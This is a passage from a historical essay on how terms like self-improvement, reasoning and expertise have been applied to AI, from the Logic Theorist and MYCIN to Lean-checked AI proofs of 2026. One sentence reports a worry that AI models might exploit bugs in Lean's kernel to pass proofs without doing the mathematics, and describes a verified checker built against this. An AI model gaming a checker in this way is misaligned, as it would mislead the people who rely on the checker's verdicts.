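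Anthropic and Lambert both use Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that limits how much faster a process can get when only part of it speeds up. If people do a tenth of the work and machines do the rest instantly, the process can go at most ten times faster. Lambert expects the human share to remain, while Anthropic expects it to shrink. Anthropic also reports that the bottleneck has already moved from writing code to reviewing it.

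### Four questions about self-improvement

The definitions differ over what changes, who chooses the goal, who checks the result, and whether each gain has to help produce the next.

| Account | What changes | Who chooses the goal | Who checks the result | Must each gain help produce the next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | The next machine | Unspecified | Unspecified | Yes, for an explosion |
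| Yudkowsky, 2008 | The AI's own algorithms | A person, at least at first | Unspecified | No, the process may stall |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The next model | The AI | The AI, with people overseeing | Expected, but not part of the definition |
| Institute for Security and Technology | The AI's design, training or code | Unspecified | Unspecified | Yes |
| Willison, 2026 | The next model | Unspecified | Unspecified | No |

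The choice of definition affects whether the same events count as recursive self-improvement. Favaro and Clark thought that in the most likely future, AI does most of the development, the gains compound, and people still set the direction. That would not qualify under Anthropic's definition, but it probably would under the institute's, which doesn't specify who sets the direction.

People may check a program's results by setting the test in advance. Lenat inspected EURISKO's heuristics every morning, but Samuel could leave his checkers program playing all night because he had already defined winning. Both Samuel's program and a fully autonomous AI laboratory run by themselves, but that description leaves out how much people decided beforehand.

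It is hardest to observe whether one gain helps produce the next, because this takes at least two rounds. Suppose a company needs twelve months to build a better model without AI, and eight with the help of its current model. The model after that is an equally large improvement, built on the same budget. If it also takes eight months, the company is like the self-compiling compiler, which went from 60 minutes to 30 and stayed there. If it takes six months, and the next one four, each model is making the company better at building models. A speed-up measured over a single year, such as the one that the evaluator METR estimated for Anthropic in 2026, could be the start of either pattern.

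## Theorem provers and the word reasoning

Software can check a language model's answers in some subjects, including mathematics, but programs that handle proofs are much older than language models. In the 1950s, some of their builders said these programs could think, whereas mathematicians now tend to describe the proof assistant Lean as a tool.

### The Logic Theorist

In January 1956 Herbert Simon told a class that he and Allen Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. The machine was still only the design of a program, the Logic Theorist, which they were writing with Cliff Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation. To test it, they gave cards to Simon's family and some graduate students, who each acted as one part of the program. The program ran on a RAND computer later that year.

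The Logic Theorist searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the book in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The theorems came from a chapter on statements built from "not", "or" and "if", where a proof can use five axioms and any earlier theorem. Deriving everything that follows from the axioms would have produced mostly useless statements, so the program started from the statement it had to prove and worked backward.

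To prove "if p, then p", for example, the program could search its list for a theorem that begins with "if p", such as "if p, then p or p". It then only had to get from "p or p" to "p", and the axiom "if p or p, then p" completed the proof. To prove a statement B, the program could also look for a theorem of the form "if A, then B" and try to prove A instead. Each method replaced one goal with another that might be easier. To limit the number of goals, the program used rules of thumb, such as ignoring theorems that did not look enough like the goal. *The Logic Theory Machine*, the 1956 report on the design, compares these heuristics to the ones people use to solve problems.

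The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the chapter. One proof took 12 minutes, and the program stopped without a proof of another theorem after 23 minutes. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* describes the program's proof of theorem 2.85 as new and better than the original. According to the same page, the program proved theorems as well as a talented mathematician, but a talented mathematician would be very unlikely to fail on 14 theorems this elementary.

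According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, the Journal of Symbolic Logic was unwilling to publish a short article by Newell, Shaw and Simon that listed the Logic Theorist as a co-author. Russell was friendlier in a reply quoted in Man Without Qualities' *Principia Mathematica* (2010). He was delighted that the book "can now be done by machinery" and wished he had known before he and Whitehead spent ten years doing it by hand. Calling the program "machinery" is far from calling it a "thinking machine", but Simon and Newell went further in a 1958 paper, writing that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create". They predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem.

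Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, one of the two that Backus had mentioned at Teddington, also worked backward. A geometrical goal can lead to many subgoals, such as showing that one of several pairs of triangles is congruent. Gelernter therefore supplied a diagram as a list of coordinates, and the program discarded any subgoal that was false in the diagram. It proved its first theorem in 1959. A year later, Gelernter and two colleagues reported that it had solved many problems from school textbooks and examinations. They doubted that any but the brightest students could have solved the hardest ones using the same few concepts and theorems.

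### Wang's program

The logician Hao Wang thought that Newell, Shaw and Simon had chosen a poor method. In 1958 he wrote his own program for the IBM 704, without trying to imitate people, and published the results in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960). In *Hao Wang on the formalisation of mathematics*, Paulson (2023) thinks Wang almost certainly used assembly language, though Fortran was available.

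Wang's program also started from the goal, but every step removed one "not", "or" or "if", and no step required a guess. To prove "if p or p, then p", it would assume "p or p" and take "p" as the goal. Removing the "or" leaves two cases, and in each, p is both the assumption and the goal, so nothing remains to prove. Because a statement contains a limited number of these words, the program always stopped, either with a proof or after showing that the statement was not a theorem.

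The program proved more than 200 theorems in about 37 minutes, all but three of which went to reading cards and printing. Proving the 52 theorems that the Logic Theorist had attempted took less than half a minute. The two programs ran on different computers, but the difference in speed is far too large for hardware to explain. In *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?* (2011), Stephen Cook, a computer scientist and Wang's former doctoral student, gives the total as 220, which was every theorem of this kind in the book. He adds that the program proved over 100 theorems in a richer logic that deals with "every" and "some".

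Wang wrote that nobody needs a butcher's knife to kill a chicken, and that Newell, Shaw and Simon had failed to kill the chicken even with the knife. They had shown that their heuristics did better than generating every possible proof in turn, but Wang thought the comparison unfair because that exact method was especially inefficient. He took his own results to show that machines should carry out long, exact procedures, which they are good at. He proposed a new field that would treat proofs as numerical analysis treats calculations.

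Newell and Simon already knew that exact methods existed for this kind of logic. They wanted to find out how people discover proofs without a method that is sure to work, and a faster program could not have helped them learn that. They later recorded students thinking aloud while working on logic problems and used the recordings to help design the General Problem Solver.

So Wang's figures are strong evidence that proving these theorems doesn't require human-like thinking, but they don't count against the Logic Theorist as a model of human thought. The historian Stephanie Dick raises a different problem for the model in *Of Models and Machines* (2015). To get the program running on RAND's computer, its programmers had to invent ways of managing a very small memory, which had little to do with how a person does logic. Davis, whose own program proved in 1954 that the sum of two even numbers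 is even, writes drily in *The Early History of Automated Deduction* (2001) of early programs that "purported to implement" the higher human faculties.

### A proof by resolution

In 1965 the logician J. Alan Robinson published a rule called resolution, which many later theorem provers used. He described his logic as "machine-oriented". Traditional rules of inference use steps small enough for a person to check at a glance, and Robinson saw no reason to limit a machine to steps that small.

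A resolution program first rewrites every statement as a list of alternatives joined by "or". Suppose it has to prove that Fortran's translator has a bug, given that every compiler is a program and every program has a bug. It adds the denial of the conclusion and looks for a contradiction:

1. x is not a compiler, or x is a program.
2. x is not a program, or x has a bug.
3. Fortran's translator is a compiler.
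4. Fortran's translator does not have a bug.

The rule applies to two statements when one contains a claim and the other contains its denial. It cancels that pair and joins whatever is left into a new statement. When x in statement 2 is replaced with Fortran's translator, statement 4 is the denial of one of its claims. Cancelling that pair leaves statement 5, that the translator is not a program. Applying the rule to statements 5 and 1 gives statement 6, that the translator is not a compiler. This contradicts statement 3, and cancelling the two leaves nothing. So if statements 1 to 3 are true, the denial in statement 4 must be false.

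Each step is just matching and cancelling, and would work equally well if "compiler" and "bug" were nonsense words. It is mechanical in the same sense that de Prony called his workers' additions mechanical. The hard part is choosing which statements to combine, because a difficult problem can produce millions of them. Specialists named the field "automated reasoning" and still call it that.

### From SAINT to computer algebra

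Calculus students learn a fixed set of rules for differentiating a formula, which means finding its rate of change. The reverse, integration, seems to require ingenuity. James Slagle's 1961 AI thesis at MIT described SAINT, a program for solving integration problems from first-year courses. Slagle tested it on 86 problems, 54 of them from MIT exams, and it solved 84.

The integral of x·e^(x²) is not in a table of standard integrals, so a student might try substituting u for x². This gives half the integral of e^u, which is in the table, and the answer is e^(x²)/2. SAINT worked similarly. It looked for standard forms, applied changes that were always safe, and then tried likely substitutions, using rules of thumb to decide which branch to explore first.

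Later programs needed fewer guesses. In 1967 Joel Moses, also at MIT, finished a program that usually identified the type of problem and went straight to a suitable method. When SAINT failed on a problem, nobody could tell whether the problem had no answer or the program had missed it. In 1969 the mathematician Robert Risch published a procedure that can also show when no answer exists in terms of the usual functions, as with e^(x²) on its own.

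Methods of this kind went into MACSYMA, a large algebra system at MIT, and then into commercial products such as Maple and Mathematica. By the 1990s students could buy pocket calculators that did symbolic integration. People call this software computer algebra, and few of its users would think of it as AI. SAINT did solve the problems that Slagle said it solved, but people later learned that exact methods could replace much of the searching, which had been the part that looked like intelligence.

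### Three computer proofs

Simon and Newell's prediction of an important new theorem within ten years did not come true. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, at least one of which must occur in every map. A computer then took about 1,200 hours to show that none of them could occur in a smallest map that needed five colours, so no such map exists.

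Most of the argument that followed was about whether this was a proof. The journal's editors wanted an independent program to check the result. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that nobody could survey the whole proof, so accepting it meant accepting something like the result of an experiment. When Haken's son lectured on the proof, the older mathematicians in the audience reportedly distrusted the computer, and the younger ones distrusted the 700 pages worked out by hand. Appel and Haken also made a claim about intelligence, which attracted less attention. They wrote in 1977 that their program had begun to surprise them, and had surpassed them "in some aspects of the 'intellectual' as well as the mechanical parts" of the task.

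The proof of the Robbins conjecture had a very different reception. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three particular equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Good mathematicians failed to settle the question for sixty years. In 1996 William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory gave it to a prover called EQP, which found a proof in about eight days by repeatedly replacing expressions with equal ones. The New York Times headline was "Computer Math Proof Shows Reasoning Power", and the article said people would have called the proof creative if a human had thought of it.

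The proof was short enough to check by hand, so hardly anyone disputed its validity. EQP had found it without a human plan for the argument, although McCune had chosen the search settings. *AfterMath* (Dick, 2011) examines earlier work at the same laboratory and concludes that the researchers and the program produced the new mathematics together. The researchers read the output, changed the settings and ran the program again, work that a headline about the machine's reasoning power leaves out.

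In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do, but that the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. They translated the problem into a long list of "or" statements and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make all such statements true at once. The solver took two days on 800 processor cores to show that no such colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,825, and the proof filled 200 terabytes.

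Another program could check the 200-terabyte proof, so the press mostly discussed its size and whether anyone could learn anything from it. Heule and Kullmann called their own account *The Science of Brute Force*, although it also uses the phrase "brute reasoning". A SAT solver adds new statements to its list as it runs, and resolution can reproduce the steps that lead to them. EQP's steps were no more profound, but journalists seem to have used the word "reasoning" only for its proof because it looked most like one a person might have written.

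### What counts as a proof

Mathematicians and programmers also argued about what the word "proof" meant for ordinary software. Some computer scientists hoped to prove mathematically that programs were correct. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis replied that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it and use it. They thought nobody would ever do this for a long, dull proof about a program. Edsger Dijkstra, who believed strongly in proving programs correct, called their article "a political pamphlet from the middle ages".

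The sociologist Donald MacKenzie recounts this quarrel in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001). He distinguishes two often confused meanings of "proof": an argument that convinces mathematicians, and a formal sequence of steps that a machine can check. The difference mattered in a lawsuit over VIPER, a microprocessor that British defence scientists promoted in the late 1980s and whose design they said they had proved correct. Charter Technologies, which had bought the right to use VIPER, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, arguing that no complete proof existed. One software engineer objected that if only machine-checked proofs counted, most of mathematics would be unproved. The company went out of business before a judge could rule on the meaning of "proof".

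### The proofs of autumn 2026

For a long time, writing a formal proof that a computer could check took an enormous amount of human work. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 person-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its models had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

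By then models were also finding new proofs. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is roughly that a simple estimate of the number of primes up to n is never off by much more than the square root of n. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Alpöge published no readable version. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first said one would exceed 250,000 pages and later admitted that this was a joke. The real figure was about 60,000.

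The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's library of checked mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis written by experts. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

After a machine has checked a proof, someone still needs to check what the theorem states. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains why in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more, and a careless programmer might type that statement for all of Lean's natural numbers. These include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the typed version is false. Less obvious mistakes can leave a statement provable, and Lean will then correctly accept a proof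 of the wrong thing. In October OpenAI had released 722 papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of those 290, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

A checker can also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that must approve every proof, and people began to worry that a model might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had seen no agent try this unless asked to. He still wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and the Lean community used it on the Riemann hypothesis.

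Two other results of that autumn concern the difficulty of search, which had troubled theorem provers from the start. The logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about it in 1956, the year of the Logic Theorist. Gödel thought that if a machine could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, it could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions entirely. The letter appears in 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), which traces the P versus NP problem to a 1971 paper by Cook on theorem proving. The problem is whether every question whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

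3-SAT is a standard test case in which each statement given to a SAT solver has at most three alternatives. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of claims. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October, and Anthropic published its own refutation. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers found simpler proofs within days. People can therefore analyze an AI proof quickly when it is short enough.

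On 23 November both companies proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. For a table of four numbers, with a and b above c and d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Despite this similarity, there is a shortcut for computing the determinant of a large table, and the theorem rules out one of the same kind for the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent eventually outgrows every fixed power of the table's size n. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's lower limit on that number as roughly e to the power (log n)^(4/3), whereas the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps.

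Anthropic's paper lists Claude as its only author. The Journal of Symbolic Logic had been unwilling to publish a paper that listed a program even as a co-author, but Anthropic posted its paper online.

### What mathematicians make of them

Few mathematicians who have commented doubt that these theorems are true. Aaronson wrote that the Lean certificates went well beyond what a journal would normally demand. But the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent, and the VP ≠ VNP result raised it only to 96. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) quotes Tom Gur of Cambridge, who thought the work went far beyond any technique mathematicians had possessed, and Varun Kanade of Oxford, who said that P versus NP would still need new methods.

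Aaronson predicted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that mathematicians will not be satisfied with the Riemann proof until they can explain and reconstruct its ideas for themselves, which will probably take years. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the problem, has not paid. Its rules require mathematicians to understand and broadly accept a proof, and formal checking alone is not enough, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026).

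De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and put the word "proof" in quotation marks. They argue that a proof is special because readers can in principle check it for themselves. Somebody faced with 17 million lines of Lean has to trust the software. They admit that mathematicians already trust one another about fields they don't know, so the difference is partly one of degree. They ask whether a formal proof that nobody understands should be called a proof, whereas people in the VIPER dispute had asked whether anything less than a formal proof should be.

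It is also hard to say how much of the work Claude did. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta report that contrasts Alpöge's months of guiding Claude with the results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Dick's point about Argonne therefore applies more to the Riemann hypothesis than to many less famous theorems.

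### The tool and the reasoner

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the language model o1 in a post entitled *Learning to Reason with LLMs*. Companies have since used "reasoning model" for any model that produces a long stretch of working before it answers. People describe the theorem prover Lean more modestly. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, for example, Taylor (2026) explains how to use it "as a tool to improve my research".

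Lean has ancestors in AI. In the early 1970s Robin Milner developed a proof checker called LCF at Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Project, which published his description of it as one of its AI memos. Another ancestor is Automath, a language for writing mathematics that the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn designed in the late 1960s and did not present as AI. Lean's main job is to check proofs that somebody or something else has found, whereas the Logic Theorist searched for proofs itself. Language models have taken over that search, which is what Simon was talking about when he said that a machine could think, so they did not take the word "reasoning" from Lean.

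Some people already describe the new proofs less grandly. Aaronson's title jokingly borrows "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models from 2021, but many readers missed the irony and told him off for belittling the models. Tony Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* does compare Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search, though he warns that he is not a mathematician. He recalls that in March 2026 Terence Tao thought such a problem would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between old ones. In October Tao guessed that people and AI together might make further progress on it around 2050. According to Zador, mathematicians have not so far found anything fundamentally new in the proof's methods. If there is nothing of that sort to find, Tao was wrong about the problem much as Hofstadter had been wrong about chess. That does not settle whether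 Claude was reasoning, since the New York Times used the word for the far cruder search by which EQP found its proof.

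## Expert systems and the word expertise

A theorem prover reasons from statements assumed to be true, but doctors rarely know enough for certain to reason this way. Like the Logic Theorist, the medical program MYCIN worked backward from a goal, but its Stanford University developers took its rules from specialists in infectious disease, and many of its conclusions were uncertain.

The phrase "expert system" did not come into general use until about 1975, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter of the project's 1984 book. In a grant application of October 1973, the group had called MYCIN a "computer-based system" with a "consultation program" at its centre. By the time of the book, they had adopted the field's grander term and called it an expert system, meaning an AI program that offers expert-level solutions to complex problems, is understandable to people, and can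 easily take in new knowledge. MYCIN had grown in the meantime, but it was still doing the job described in the application.

### DENDRAL and the case for knowledge

MYCIN grew out of DENDRAL, which the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began at Stanford in the mid-1960s. A mass spectrometer breaks up a chemical sample with high-energy electrons and measures the fragments, and DENDRAL worked out which molecular structures could have produced them. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes DENDRAL as the first AI program to emphasise specialised knowledge over general problem-solving methods. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver had taken the opposite approach.

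Feigenbaum concluded that a program's performance depends mainly on how much knowledge of its subject it contains, and much less on how sophisticated its reasoning is. MYCIN provided some good evidence for this. Its builders took out the medical rules and kept the machinery that applied them, which they named EMYCIN. When they added other rules, the same machinery could interpret tests of lung function or give advice about tax. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the 1984 book, reports some surprise that such a simple and well-known way of reasoning was enough to produce expert-level results.

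EMYCIN suited problems in which a program weighs evidence for items on a fixed list, such as MYCIN's 120 organisms, but it was poor at planning and construction. Even in MYCIN, the final choice of drugs depended on specially written procedures, because the ordinary rules could not easily compare many combinations.

### A consultation with MYCIN

*Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a session about a real patient, a 34-year-old man whom Stanford doctors had treated without MYCIN's help. He had meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The laboratory had seen no organisms in his spinal fluid and was still waiting for the culture, so MYCIN had to infer the possible causes from other evidence.

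van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, explains how the program did this. It retrieved every rule with a conclusion that bore on its current goal and checked the rule's conditions. If it did not yet know whether a condition held, finding out became a new goal, which could lead to further rules. When no rule could supply the answer, MYCIN asked the doctor.

Its thirty-fifth question was whether the patient had caught meningitis in hospital. The user typed WHY, and MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to apply, number 545. The rule had six conditions:

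1. The infection is meningitis.
2. The laboratory saw no organisms in the stained sample.
3. The infection is bacterial.
4. The patient has no relevant history of neurosurgery.
5. The patient is more than ten days old.
6. The patient caught the infection in hospital.

If all six conditions held, there was evidence for several bacteria, including *E. coli* with a strength of 0.75 and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* with 0.5. MYCIN had already established the first five. The user asked how it had established that the patient was more than ten days old, and it replied that the user had given the patient's age as 34 years.

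MYCIN expressed the strength of a conclusion as a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, it needed these numbers because its medical advisers stated rules with phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to". DENDRAL's rules had not needed them.

When the user answered yes to question 35, rule 545 applied. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, explains that MYCIN gave a set of conditions the certainty of its least certain one. Here that was the third, at 0.98. Multiplying 0.98 by the rule's own certainty of 0.75 gives 0.735, and MYCIN recorded 0.74 for *E. coli*.

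Another rule, which used the patient's white blood cell count, also pointed to *E. coli*. MYCIN combined two favourable factors X and Y as X + Y(1 − X), so each new piece of evidence closed part of the remaining gap to 1. It reported 0.93 after this rule, so the rule's own factor must have been about 0.735, the same as the earlier one, since 0.735 + 0.735 × 0.265 is about 0.93.

These numbers did not behave like probabilities, although they look like them. An early version of MYCIN added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine favourable rules might bring the total to 0.999, and a single contrary rule of strength 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199. MYCIN ignored anything that did not exceed 0.2, so one contrary rule could outweigh all the favourable ones. Van Melle changed the formula, and the same evidence then gave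 0.99. Despite its weaknesses, the method became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to *The Certainty-Factor Model*.

The philosopher Patrick Suppes pressed the group to say whether they were modelling how expert doctors think or how they ought to think. The group answered that they were doing neither, and that they wanted a program that reached decisions as good as an expert's by steps a doctor could follow. This was a smaller claim than Newell and Simon had made for the Logic Theorist, so "expert" could describe the quality of the advice without implying anything about a mind.

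At the end of the session, MYCIN recommended ampicillin and gentamicin to cover four likely bacteria and calculated the doses from the patient's weight. When the user ruled out ampicillin, it offered gentamicin and penicillin instead.

### MYCIN against the specialists

Claims about expert-level advice are hard to test in medicine because experts disagree. Yu, Fagan and colleagues dealt with this in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* by having experts judge one another's prescriptions without knowing who had written them. The study appeared in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1979.

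A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment based on written summaries of the cases. The treatment that the hospital's doctors had actually given served as a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight outside specialists, who were not told that one of the prescribers was a computer program, then classed each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable.

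| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable or better, out of 80 | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| The hospital's own doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

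The five specialists averaged 55.5 per cent. MYCIN's lead over the best of them was only two ratings out of 80, so the study is much better evidence that it matched the specialists than that it beat them. Ten cases is also a small number, as Yu and colleagues acknowledged. They had wanted varied and challenging cases, and they explained that random ones might have been too alike. (*Major Lessons from This Work* nevertheless calls the cases "randomly selected".)

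The hospital's doctors matched MYCIN on two of the three measures, but partly by prescribing more drugs. In six of the ten cases they gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough. MYCIN prescribed more selectively, and any rare disease that somebody had entered stayed in the program.

*Major Lessons from This Work* compares the study to Turing's test because the judges could not tell which prescriptions came from a machine. But the judges saw only the prescriptions. Doctors had already examined the patients and decided which findings to write down, and somebody had to type those findings into MYCIN. The study therefore tested one part of a specialist's job, though one that many doctors found difficult.

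### Why doctors did not use it

The group had planned to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. They stopped maintaining its knowledge of infections in 1978, the year before the evaluation appeared.

A consultation with MYCIN usually meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, and the number grew as the group added rules. Doctors could not enter an important fact until the program prompted them for it. Much of the information it required was already on other computers in the same building. Few hospitals had machines that could run the program, and it covered only a few kinds of infection. *Major Lessons from This Work* concludes that doctors would rather telephone a specialist than use MYCIN.

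Some of these problems date from the decision to make MYCIN a consultant. Stanley Cohen, a clinical pharmacologist on the project, already had a system that warned doctors about drugs that interact badly. The group first wanted to extend it to warn about inappropriate antibiotics, which meant connecting it to three Stanford computers. They realised that such a monitor would have to be an "expert" on antibiotics, and that an expert could also give consultations. They chose the consultant partly because a program that questioned the doctor would let them postpone connecting the computers.

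The role was awkward for doctors too. *Major Lessons from This Work* observes that it set up the program as an "expert" and left its users asking a machine for help. In ONCOCIN, a later program for cancer treatment, some of the same researchers had the doctor propose a plan and the program interrupt only if it had a much better one. The chapter calls such programs "decision aids".

### XCON and its 6,200 rules

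The best-known commercial expert system configured computers. Digital Equipment Corporation built its VAX machines to order. A typical one had about 90 components, including cabinets, cables and disk drives, which fitted together only in certain ways. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the system, called R1, to check the orders and work out how to arrange the components. Digital renamed it XCON.

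Estimates of what the program saved Digital vary. The unsigned web page *The AI That Saved a Company $40 Million a Year* gives one figure in its title, and other accounts give $25 million. Either figure is hard to judge without knowing what Digital would otherwise have spent and whether anyone deducted the cost of keeping the program up to date.

Maintaining XCON probably took a lot of work. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or roughly a dozen every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change.

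Parnas had already used XCON to argue against expert systems in 1985. He complained that every discussion of their success cited the same program. Configuring a VAX did not sound difficult to him because engineers had designed the components and understood them well, so he expected an ordinary algorithm to work. He had also read that XCON was a "maintenance nightmare", badly structured and poorly understood, and he thought good software engineering could produce a better replacement.

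Advocates of expert systems answered that Digital had tried and failed to write conventional programs for the task. This shows that the problem was harder than it looked to Parnas, but not that it needed rules of thumb. McDermott had the advantage of knowing how Digital's specialists did the work, and a conventional programmer with the same information might have done better than the earlier ones. The number of changes is also ambiguous evidence, because Digital kept releasing new products and any program that configured them would have needed frequent revision.

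Digital's response partly supports Parnas. The company designed a new language, RIME, to make XCON easier to maintain, so it evidently agreed that the program needed a better structure. But RIME was also rule-based, and Digital used it to write XCON's successor, even though it had strong reason to abandon rules if a simple algorithm would do.

His complaint about the single example may have been unfair, because companies had reasons to keep quiet. *AI memories*, a commentator's recollections of the industry, describes a small conference in 1984 where a speaker from United Airlines said that a flight-pricing system was bringing in over $100 million a year. The commentator assumed the speaker had misspoken, though others believed him, and United didn't let anyone discuss the subject in public again for a long time. Vendors' demonstrations could be less impressive. Teknowledge, which sold tools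 for building expert systems, usually showed a wine adviser with about 40 rules, which the commentator remembers as "stunningly trivial".

### Whose expertise?

MYCIN recorded an author for each rule. The author of rule 545 was "Yu", presumably the Victor Yu who led the evaluation. The rules were a specialist's advice, written down in advance, so it is reasonable to ask whether "expert" described the program or Yu.

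Specialists found it hard to state what they knew as separate rules, so the group relied on "knowledge engineers" to question them and turn their answers into a form the program could use. When specialists thought about a problem in different terms, the group had no tool for reaching agreement, so it put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who began fieldwork among builders of expert systems in the 1980s, argued that these builders tended to treat knowledge as something to extract from one person's head. In her view, they overlooked much of what people know from working with others and never put into words.

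MYCIN's builders also used its rules in a tutoring program, GUIDON. Contrary to what they had assumed, rules good enough to treat patients were not good enough to teach students. A rule might link a symptom directly to a conclusion and leave out the three or four steps of medical reasoning in between. MYCIN could give good advice without those steps, but students needed them to understand the advice. A user who kept typing WHY could move from one rule to the next but could never find out why a rule was true.

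MYCIN also depended on the person at the keyboard. As a trick, John McCarthy once entered that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, and the program accepted this. A doctor would not have typed such nonsense, so MYCIN seldom received it. In his 1990 book *Artificial Experts*, the sociologist Harry Collins argued more generally that people constantly make up for what machines lack, usually without noticing. Even a pocket calculator depends on its user to choose the right calculation and decide how many decimal places are meaningful.

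Collins's argument resembles Polanyi's objection to Turing, and up to a point it also applies to human specialists, since a consultant on the telephone relies on the caller to describe the patient sensibly. But a consultant would have asked McCarthy what he meant. MYCIN was an expert system by the group's own definition, because it produced expert-level solutions. If being an expert also includes knowing why the advice works and noticing when a question makes no sense, then the word "expert" described Yu and his colleagues much better than it described the program.

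### What happened to the name

In the late 1980s investors and government agencies lost much of their enthusiasm for AI, and "expert system" became a less attractive label for a product. Neuron Data, which sold an expert-system tool called Nexpert Object in the 1980s, had become Blaze Software by about 2000. Its main product, Blaze Advisor, managed "business rules", such as a bank's conditions for granting a loan. The programs still applied if-then rules to the facts of a case, but the rules were now described as the business's rather than an expert's.

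Other uses of the technique lost the name "expert system" with less notice, or never had it. Tax software asks questions and applies rules to the answers, much as MYCIN did, but few of its users would call it an expert system. Hospitals use the term "decision support" for software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. Cohen's system gave such warnings before MYCIN existed, so this kind of software is not simply an expert system under a humbler name.

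Some people who dropped the name "expert systems" replaced it with a grander one, "artificial intelligence". The British Computer Society's specialist group on expert systems became its group on artificial intelligence, and its annual conference, which used the initials ES until 2002, was called AI-2003 the following year. By then, researchers at least evidently thought "AI" sounded better.

Fortran stopped being called "automatic programming" because it had become familiar, not because it had disappointed its users. Familiarity can also explain why nobody calls tax software an expert, but it cannot explain the case of MYCIN, which never became familiar to doctors. It doesn't fit XCON very well either. Digital used XCON for years, but adding new knowledge to it became steadily harder, and easily adding knowledge was one of the things MYCIN's builders had said an expert system should allow.

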